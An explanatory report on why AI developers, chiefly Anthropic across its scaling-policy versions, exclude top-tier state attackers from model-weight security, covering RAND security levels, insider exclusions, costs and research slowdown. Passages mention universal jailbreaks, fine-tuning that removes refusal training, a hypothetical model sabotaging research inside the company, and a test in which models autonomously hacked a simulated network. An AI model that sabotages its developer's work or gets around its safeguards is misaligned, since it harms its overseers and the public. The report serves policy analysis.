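# Why AI developers say defending against state attackers is beyond their responsibility

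## What does it mean to leave state attackers out of a security commitment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Among other things, these policies describe how each company will protect its models from theft and which attackers it commits to keep out.

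Most of the commitments do not promise protection against the strongest state attackers. A state attacker is a government agency, or a group working for one, that tries to steal, alter or sabotage a model. Developers and their defenders argue that current models do not warrant such protection, that it would cost too much and slow research, that a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals, and that only governments can stop a top intelligence service.

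### Model weights and what a thief gains

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and producing them takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. The American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices date from the GPT-4 generation, but they show how much more it can cost to train a model than to use one.

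A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research. It says that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further for new purposes) without doing any research first. A stolen training method helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a state with its own AI laboratories may learn from a stolen model as well as use it.

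The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, usage monitoring and account bans all run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the stolen weights, but Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that fine-tuning probably makes such safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

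A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. The copy sits on a machine outside the developer's control, and whoever holds it can copy it again. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, and points to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The law can help in some cases. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing about weights that developers release openly, observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which affects how well take-down requests work. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model in its own data center has no reason to comply with a take-down request.

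### RAND's attackers and security levels

The usual standard for protection against theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues cited above for its cost figures. The team interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how likely each of five kinds of attacker was to succeed with each method. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each kind of attacker, and assigned protective measures to them. In general, a measure first appears at the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the method it blocks. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

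| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy; an insider-threat program |
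| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on an isolated network, with no outside connection, except in production use; eight independent layers |

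The promise is weaker at SL5, the highest security level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, keeps the word "plausibly".

The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less on what the two highest levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration and says they are not a compliance standard. The levels also cover only theft, so a high rating does not establish that a state would fail to alter a model or sabotage its training.

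### How wide the range of state attackers is

RAND's categories describe operations, and a single intelligence service can mount operations of very different strength. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, but they reserve the SL5 kind for a handful of targets. A state group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies may be no harder to repel than a competent criminal. A "top-tier state attacker" is one of the few most capable intelligence services running an operation it treats as a top priority, so the term is much narrower than "state attacker".

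Methods do not separate states from criminals as neatly as one might expect. Take the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so that no patch exists when an attacker uses it. RAND gave a cybercrime syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day against an average technology company, and gave it the same chance of success with bribery. States stand out when an operation needs a large supply of such flaws, or years of patience:

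- For direct access to zero-days at scale, the estimate was 20 to 40 percent for a syndicate, 60 to 80 percent for a standard state operation and more than 80 percent for a top-priority one.
- For planting a job candidate inside the company, it rose from at most 20 percent to 40 to 60 percent, and then to more than 80 percent.
- For reaching into an isolated network, a standard state operation did no better than a syndicate, at 20 to 40 percent. A top-priority operation had a 60 to 80 percent chance.

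An attacker can also tamper with hardware or services before the developer buys them. RAND gave both kinds of state operation a more than 80 percent chance of compromising a company through its equipment and services, and a syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance.

These estimates are for a victim with only basic security, except where the method targets a particular defense, and success means getting closer to the weights, which might still take several more steps to reach. A well-defended developer should therefore fare better. On the other hand, many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on publicly known cases would be too low. The experts also disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers.

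An exclusion that seems to concern only foreign spies can also cover a trusted employee acting alone. Insiders are people with legitimate access to a developer's systems, and they may act for themselves or for a state. They include a disgruntled engineer, an employee whom a foreign service bribes or blackmails, and an agent who took the job in order to steal. RAND places insiders at SL3 because they have few resources but a great deal of access, and gives the example of a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's policy calls the risk "basic" when the insider has no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" when the insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. A senior researcher who works with the weights therefore poses a sophisticated risk even without any training in espionage, and the policy's ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic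 activated in May 2025, does not undertake to stop such a person. The standard also excludes employees whom a state has compromised.

A security commitment can exclude the most dangerous state attackers and still cover less dangerous ones. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, aims to stop state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that specifically target the company. It would therefore be inaccurate to say without qualification that Anthropic either "excludes state attackers" or "protects against states."

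### What "out of scope" promises

An attacker is out of scope when a security commitment does not promise to stop it. The developer may still make some effort against that attacker, and many defenses work against any attacker. For example, an interface that keeps a criminal from copying the weights also obstructs a spy, who must then find a harder route. Anthropic excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, but in the same passage it commits to strengthening its protections against insiders in preparation for higher security levels. Attackers who are in scope may also still succeed, because the ASL-3 standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", not all of them.

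Leaving an attacker out of scope reduces what the company must show before it proceeds. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that crosses certain danger thresholds needs ASL-3 security. Anthropic must then map the threats from in-scope attackers, put controls in place, plan audits that include independent testing, and document why these measures suffice. If it cannot meet the standard, it must find interim measures that give the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights. None of these requirements applies to out-of-scope attackers, so the company may deploy the model even if it knows that a determined intelligence service could probably steal it.

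That permission depends on what testing finds about a given model, so it could cease to apply to a more capable one. The policy excludes the stronger state programs because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A model that gave substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program would cross a higher threshold, for which Anthropic expected to require stronger security.

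A developer can also recommend a level of protection for the whole industry without committing to reach it alone. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for all AI companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, explains that protection at RAND's SL4, which means withstanding most state operations, is now among the "industry-wide recommendations". GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the separation and opens with the recommendations for the industry.

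### Three claims that often run together

The reasons for leaving state attackers out rest on three different claims.

Anthropic's 2025 policy claims that protection against state attackers is not needed yet, because the company's model should add little to what a capable state program could already do.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a company cannot provide security against state attackers. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

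**Defending against state attackers is not a company's job.** On this view, stopping foreign spies is the government's work, just as nobody asks an airline to fight off military jets.

A remark such as "nobody can expect a company to stop a nation-state" blends the last two claims, that a company cannot provide the protection and that doing so is not its job. It can sound persuasive because the listener does not have to decide which one is meant. But the three claims call for different evidence. Whether the protection is needed depends on what a model can do and what a state would gain from it, so the answer can change with each new release. Whether a company can provide it depends on engineering, money and access to government help. A weaker version of this second claim is that the company could provide the protection, but only by bearing costs that its rivals do not. Whose job it is depends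 on who creates the risk, who profits from it and who is best placed to reduce it, and measurement cannot settle that question.

None of the three claims establishes the others. A company might be unable to stop a top-tier state attacker and still have a duty not to build a model that such an attacker would badly want. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied this reasoning to less capable attackers when it made deleting the weights the last resort. A company might also be able to afford stronger protection but reasonably decline it because the model is not dangerous enough. The following sections therefore test the three claims separately.

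## Which state attackers have developers excluded, and do current models need protection from them?

Anthropic has explicitly argued in public that its models do not yet need protection from the more determined state attackers. Since October 2024 it has also named the attackers it excludes. The attackers it excludes and its reasons for excluding them have both changed since the first version of its policy.

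| Version | In effect from | What Anthropic undertook against states | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Make theft significantly expensive for a state | Stronger protection, postponed to higher safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Withstand state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programs that target the company; highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
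| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same | The same programs; all insiders compromised by a state; all "sophisticated" insiders |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Keep existing protections and research stronger ones | Security at about RAND's SL4, now a recommendation to the whole industry |

### From "significant expense" to a list of exclusions

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that before training a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would make sure that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". In a footnote, it postponed stronger measures against states to higher safety levels, along with measures against about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It did so because it expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first.

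Anthropic only sketched the requirements for ASL-4, the next level up. It said theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees and the model itself helped them. Anthropic thought this would probably take new security research and several years of planning.

Version 2.0 replaced the promise about expense with lists. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company undertook to be highly protected against most attempts by these attackers:

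- hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause
- criminal hacker groups and organized cybercrime groups
- terrorist organizations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target it, for example by compromising an insider or by combining flaws in a way nobody has used before (a "novel attack chain"). It also excluded the ten or so non-state groups with state-level backing that can build such chains from zero-days. In a footnote, it excluded highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised, but promised to reduce most other insider risk.

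Anthropic presented the lists as a clarification. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the new version, the original poster complained that the standard had become vaguer because Anthropic had dropped many specific security measures. A commenter replied that naming the attackers made the commitment clearer where it mattered most, and the poster came to agree. The lists do make it easier to tell what Anthropic has promised, but they also turned a partial promise about targeted state attacks into an exclusion.

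Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025, specified which abilities would require protection from state attackers. A model would need that protection if it could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons program, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI development, which Anthropic defined as fitting about two years of progress into one. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need only ASL-3 security.

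That last decision quietly loosened Anthropic's policy. In October 2024, a single threshold had covered both automating a junior researcher's job and dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic expected that threshold to require protection from states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". After Anthropic split the threshold in two, automating a junior researcher's job no longer required that protection.

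Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and widened the exclusion of insiders to cover every state-compromised insider, however unsophisticated, and every insider who has or can request access to systems that process model weights. In its version history, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

Eight days later, the company applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states more bluntly than the policy that "nation-state attackers" are out of scope. It also excludes groups at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for well-resourced intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. Undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups remain in scope.

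Until the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, version 3.0, Anthropic had to meet a higher standard once a model crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry protect models from state attackers, on the ground that one developer's caution does little if its rivals carry on.

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, presents Anthropic's own plans alongside these recommendations. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

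The gap is similar for a model that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers show that using the model or stealing its weights would not make even users backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This also covers malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyze all critical AI development inside the company. It had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. These projects may lead to protection from states, but they do not commit the company to having it by any date.

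### The timing of the May 2025 change

The sharpest criticism of version 2.2 was about its timing. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3, that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been violating its own policy until it changed the footnote.

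Greenblatt had no direct evidence of a breach and listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the stricter standard for a while with measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security assessment might have revealed a weakness that the company covered with temporary measures. Nobody outside the company could tell what had happened, and Greenblatt took this as a reason for outside audits.

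Outsiders also cannot easily judge how much the change weakened security, because Anthropic did not publish how many employees can reach "systems that process model weights" or define the phrase. Greenblatt argued that it could include a large share of the technical staff if it covers anyone who works with weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That would weaken the defense against attackers who are still in scope, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that does not defend against what an employee could do with that access may struggle to stop a criminal who is using the employee's account.

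In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt partly defended companies that loosen a safety policy late. He argued that when nobody understands a risk well in advance, an honest company will sometimes do this because it has learned more as the decision approaches and reasonably concluded that a lower standard is enough. He conceded that a biased company would do the same, and that outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. Greenblatt replied that people need time to comment on a safety policy before it applies, so a late weakening should count against a company unless it explains the change well.

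Anthropic published its explanation in the changelog, its record of amendments to the policy. It argues there that the model's dangers did not warrant protection from the excluded insiders, but does not explain why it made the change when it did. The company defended its amendment process when a journalist asked about another change, in which it dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic can update the policy at any time. The spokesperson said that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change, and that the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This does not answer Greenblatt's question about compliance before May 14.

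When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, it had not yet determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them and adopted them as a precaution. Greenblatt did not think a period of weaker security for that model was a very big deal, and judged other companies' security commitments to be worse.

### Reasons at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security controls to how dangerous a model's abilities are and describes those controls in general terms. It does not separate the attackers OpenAI will try to stop from those it won't, and it gives no reason for leaving states out.

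The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework match RAND's security levels to a model's abilities, with higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind says it does not simply demand the most security possible because strict measures can slow innovation and limit access to useful models, and because one developer's security achieves much less if others do not take similar measures.

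Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits protection against theft to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. These limits appeal to ability and cost, but Meta does not develop them into an argument or give a separate reason concerning states.

None of these documents, nor any version of Anthropic's policy, says outright that defending against states is not the developer's duty. Anthropic comes closest when it declines to follow its own recommendations unilaterally, but its argument there is about what a single company can achieve. In their written policies, the developers base their case for excluding state attackers on need, cost and competition.

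### Why Anthropic thought the protection was not needed

Anthropic's general principle is that safeguards should be proportional to risk, so that a company can concentrate its strictest measures on its most dangerous models without needlessly holding back the rest. Under this principle, a company need not protect a model's weights from a thief who could do very little more harm with them than without them.

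For targeted state programs, Anthropic expected its tests of each model to confirm that the answer was "very little". It made a more detailed case for insiders in the version 2.2 changelog, where it considered in turn the two dangers that require ASL-3 security.

A model could help people with only basic scientific training make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic's scenarios involve large numbers of such people using a model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which is a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, could bring this about quickly because anyone who learns it can use it. Theft of the model's weights is a less likely route. Few employees could steal them, so Anthropic concluded that excluding those employees from the attackers it defends against does not significantly change the risk.

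The research danger comes from a model that can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic worried mainly that such a model might sabotage work inside the company, and concluded that this threat generally does not depend on theft. The model is already on the company's systems, so keeping thieves out would not stop it.

The reasoning is sound if these scenarios cover the main ways a stolen model could do harm. But the changelog's purpose was to justify leaving out insiders, and its two scenarios barely cover what a foreign intelligence service would do with a copy.

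### Would a state thief add to the biological danger?

A state with a weapons program already employs trained biologists, so it gains little from a model that is dangerous because it helps beginners reach a basic standard. The proportionality argument is convincing on this point, and even Greenblatt had some sympathy for it. The doubt is about who else might get the model after a state steals it.

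A thief may want the weights for reasons unrelated to biology, such as their commercial value. Greenblatt worries that more thieves will try as models become more valuable, and that a stolen model could then spread widely. A state could pass its copy to an allied group or lose it to another thief. The beginners in Anthropic's scenario would then have a model without safeguards and wouldn't need to find a jailbreak.

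Anthropic's documents support part of this objection. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic explains that making a biological weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so a beginner would need help repeatedly. Stolen weights running on someone else's computers would allow this kind of "persistent and unfettered access". In 2023, Anthropic also gave the danger of a malicious or careless person running a stolen model as the main reason for ASL-3 security.

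A stolen model is also a longer-lasting problem than a jailbreak. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, but it has no way to repair a stolen copy of a model. Counting how often each event happens therefore understates the harm from theft.

Theft also makes up a larger share of the risk as filters against jailbreaks improve. Suppose, for illustration, that jailbreaks account for 90 percent of the risk that beginners obtain an unguarded model, and theft for 10 percent. If better filters remove nine tenths of the jailbreak risk, jailbreaks contribute 9 points, while theft, though unchanged, contributes 10. Anthropic introduced stronger filters against biological misuse in the same month that it argued theft mattered less than jailbreaks.

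A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. Releasing it would reveal the theft and give the same abilities to the state's enemies. The case for excluding top-tier state attackers is therefore fairly strong when a model helps only beginners. The case for excluding insiders who act alone is weaker, because they may not have these reasons to keep the model to themselves.

### Would a state gain from stealing an AI researcher?

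A state with its own AI laboratories could use the stolen model for its own AI research. This danger would not involve sabotage inside Anthropic, and the changelog does not cover it.

In 2023, Anthropic suggested that one sign of an ASL-4 model would be that its weights gave "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". In 2024, it warned that automated research could greatly increase the pace of AI development and lead to unpredictable advances. Anyone who runs the model could pose these dangers, and a state that stole it is a good example.

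A model that can only just replace a junior researcher may speed up a laboratory's work by a modest amount. Greenblatt guessed at a speedup of about one and a half times, and mentioned a forecast of about two times. A thief would also need chips to run many copies of the model. But ASL-3 security has to last until a model reaches the next threshold. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI was making research about five times faster, and he considered ASL-3 far too weak for models in that range. These are rough personal estimates, but whatever the exact numbers, a standard chosen for the least capable model in a range also has to protect the more capable ones.

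Anthropic's current way of measuring the threshold widens this gap. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress reaches about double its earlier pace for reasons plausibly related to automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that faster research would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady.

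A threshold based on overall progress is a reasonable way to look for runaway progress, but a poor guide to what a thief would gain. If AI tools doubled every researcher's output but a chip shortage kept overall progress from speeding up, the threshold would not be crossed. A state that stole the model would still get the tool that doubles researchers' output, and it might not face the same shortage.

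The argument also relies on tests that can show which side of a threshold a model is on, and such tests have become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Developers left states out because testing should confirm that states would gain little, so less conclusive tests weaken the argument even if the model has not crossed the threshold.

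### Does a theft today expose later models?

A stolen model does not improve when the developer trains a better one, so its value to a state with its own laboratories falls as the field advances. This supports accepting the risk to today's model and strengthening security later, before building a dangerous one.

But a thief can also use better prompting, new tools or further training to bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. In version 2.2, Anthropic left a margin in its tests for the possibility that someone steals a model in the following months and develops it until it crosses a danger threshold. It also warned that such effects are very difficult to estimate. The margin covers only those months and techniques open to a group with moderate resources, while a state can keep a copy for years and spend far more on it.

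The access an intelligence service gains to steal one model can matter more than the model itself. If the service has recruited an engineer, hidden a foothold in the company's network, or tampered with a component before delivery, it keeps that access when the company releases a new model. A developer that tightens its security only when a dangerous model arrives may do so after the service has already gained access.

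If security that would make theft prohibitively costly for a state takes several years of planning, as Anthropic guessed in 2023, a company also has to start long before its tests show that a model needs it. Anthropic's promised improvements against insiders and its moonshot projects are part of this early preparation. "Not needed yet" can therefore justify running today's model under weaker protection, but not putting off work on stronger protection.

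### Do the cyber abilities of late 2026 change the answer?

In 2025, Anthropic focused its case on biological weapons and automated research, and treated cyberattacks separately. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed the ability to carry out sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as something to investigate, but set no threshold or fixed security requirement for it. Anthropic thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary if defenders could use the same abilities. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 covers two kinds of biological and chemical weapons work, misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but has no separate entry for cyberattacks.

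Models have since become much better at them. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attack and defense. This one imitated a company's network. The institute had hardened it and had not deliberately planted any way to break in.

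The institute set two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, to attack the network without human help. Both compromised it in every completed run and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The institute concluded that the December result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

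The task was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test therefore does not show that either model could get past an alert security team. The institute also did not measure how much a skilled state hacker would gain from the models' help.

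However, switching off the safeguards makes the test more relevant to theft, because a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters or monitoring.

How much a state would gain from stealing a model depends on the state. The most capable intelligence services already have hundreds of specialists who can break into hardened networks, so a stolen model would mainly let them attack more targets at once. The $168 leaves out the work of choosing a target, staying hidden and using what the attack yields, so it is not comparable with the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation. But if a model can do even part of the specialists' work at such a price, a service will probably be able to attack considerably more networks.

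A model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could give a less capable state skills it does not have. Anthropic's exclusion covers any state program that specifically targets the company, including those of second-rank cyber powers. Anthropic's reason in 2025 was that a model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", but it was writing about earlier, weaker models. That is hard to maintain for a less capable state and a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that wanted to rely on this argument for such a model would need new evidence about what states can already do without one.

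The argument fails even if models help defenders. Defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which may well reduce the overall danger. But they can do this while the model stays on the developer's servers. They need time to fix the flaws they find, and a hostile state that steals the model has the same tool during that time.

As AI models get better at hacking, it also becomes harder to separate the attackers Anthropic includes from those it leaves out. The ASL-3 lists depend heavily on who can devise a novel attack chain. In 2024 Anthropic counted only about ten non-state groups with state-level backing that could do so using zero-days. If a model can do original security research in a run costing a few hundred dollars, many more groups may soon be able to attempt such attacks, including the criminal gangs that Anthropic has committed to defend against.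 To keep that commitment, the company would have to defend against methods it once associated mainly with states.

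## What would state-level security cost in money and in research speed?

A developer may accept that its model would be dangerous in a state's hands and still object that protecting it would take too much money and research time. The money would go to buildings, equipment and staff. Research would slow down because people who work behind heavy security get less done. For Anthropic at least, money is a much weaker objection in late 2026 than it was a year earlier. Lost research time is harder to dismiss and harder to check. Anthropic has built a prototype to measure the loss, but its public account of the work contains no figure.

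### What SL4 and SL5 would add

To reach SL4 or SL5, the RAND levels meant to stop state operations, a developer would need measures of five main kinds.

| Measure | What it costs in money | What it costs in research time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated data centers | Separate sites, guards, and chips that other teams cannot share | Moving code, data and results across the barrier |
| Vetted staff | Background checks and continued monitoring | Waiting for clearance; a smaller pool of recruits |
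| Strict compartments | Duplicate systems and administrators | Asking for access; repeating work that another team has done |
| Few approved software tools | Reviewers and in-house replacements | Doing without a new tool until someone has checked it |
| Trusted hardware | Inspections and a short list of suppliers | Waiting longer for new equipment |

Isolating the network would change a researcher's day the most. At an ordinary AI company, a researcher can start an experiment from a laptop, download a free code library, look up an error message and send a chart to a colleague within a few minutes. On an isolated network, somebody has to inspect the library and carry it in, and the chart can leave only by a narrow, monitored route. The researcher may have to travel to a guarded building to do any of this.

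Compartmentalization limits what a spy can learn by giving each employee only the information they need. It also slows research, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need. If teams aren't allowed to discuss their work with each other, one may spend a month on an idea that another tried last year without success.

The independent layers of security that RAND requires, eight of them at SL5, raise the cost. No single flaw should let an attacker through two layers, so a developer has to buy or build different systems instead of installing the same product eight times. It also has to employ people who understand each system.

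Anthropic already uses lighter versions of some of these measures. By May 2025, employees who needed access to model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expired. Company devices ran only approved programs, and Anthropic bought some hardware from a restricted list of vendors. It introduced stricter rules for changing sensitive code, and reported that they worked "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because Claude helped review routine changes.

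This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about SL5. A ten-minute approval is a small nuisance to an engineer who needs it once a week, but stricter security means more engineers need it twenty times a day, which is a serious obstacle.

### Can a leading developer afford it?

The dollar figures in RAND's scale are the attacker's budgets, so they don't measure what defense would cost. A defender might spend far more or far less, depending on how many sites, chips and employees it has to protect.

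Anthropic has published one measure of its security effort, the share of its employees who work on security. In the ASL-3 standard, the company expected that 5 to 10 percent would need to do so. In May 2025 the share was 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

Even a large increase in security staff would cost little compared with Anthropic's current revenue. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees raised the share working on security from 5 to 10 percent, and each of the 250 new people cost $1 million a year. The total would be $250 million a year. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the new staff would cost about 0.4 percent of its revenue. Finding 250 skilled people whom the company can trust with its most sensitive systems would probably be harder than paying them.

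Buildings, equipment and idle chips would cost more. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). A security program costing $4 billion a year, again an invented figure, would use about 3 percent of that cash annually.

At $1 billion a quarter, the same program would use up more than half of the company's adjusted operating profit. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, on a slightly lower revenue figure of $16.8 billion, which works out to a profit of about $1.8 billion.

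The cost of state-level security depends largely on whether it grows with the amount of computing power a company buys. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and expects the company to need more. If secure sites, inspected hardware and unshared chips added 5 percent to that bill, the extra cost would be $40 billion, or nearly a third of the company's cash. Anthropic would pay this over the life of the contracts, but it would still be a burden. If the main costs are instead fixed, such as designing a secure site once and copying it, they would become a smaller share of the company's spending as it buys more computing power.

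Revenue growth has also quickly made state-level security more affordable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025, which was therefore at most about $1.4 billion. The hypothetical $1 billion program would have taken over 70 percent of revenue then, compared with about 6 percent now. A company that judged state-level security unaffordable in 2025 may have been right, but it would need to redo the calculation using current revenue.

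Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, states that the company is a public benefit corporation. The law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This does not oblige Anthropic to buy any particular level of security, but it lets the directors spend more on security than profit alone would justify. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that outside experts want developers to spend more.

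AI may also reduce the labor cost. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around its filters against biological weapons misuse. The company tested the system on eight questions against each of three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, it matched or beat the best entry from outside researchers who had competed for rewards. It took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks to months. Testing a filter is a different task from testing a data center's security, but both have relied on scarce experts.

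### How much would research slow down?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, made the argument about research speed when the company released the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky worked at Anthropic but was giving personal views.

The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross the thresholds at which the earlier policy called for protection from state-backed programs. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For instance, the company might have to release its models only in very limited settings.

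Karnofsky argued that if the best-resourced states made model weights a top target, defending them would require extreme measures that "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company".

This claim about a trade-off leaves open the possibility that a company could build such security if it were willing to slow down. A reader who would welcome slower AI development could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that the company should do so. Karnofsky opposes this mainly because other developers would carry on.

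Karnofsky also did not estimate how much "high-velocity" research would slow down, and had been pushing for the policy change for about a year. But Karnofsky had watched the company try to meet its existing standard. Some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 security should stop even skilled engineers with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time the company had. RAND expects a developer to handle insiders at SL3, two levels below SL5, so by Karnofsky's account Anthropic was already short of time at that lower level.

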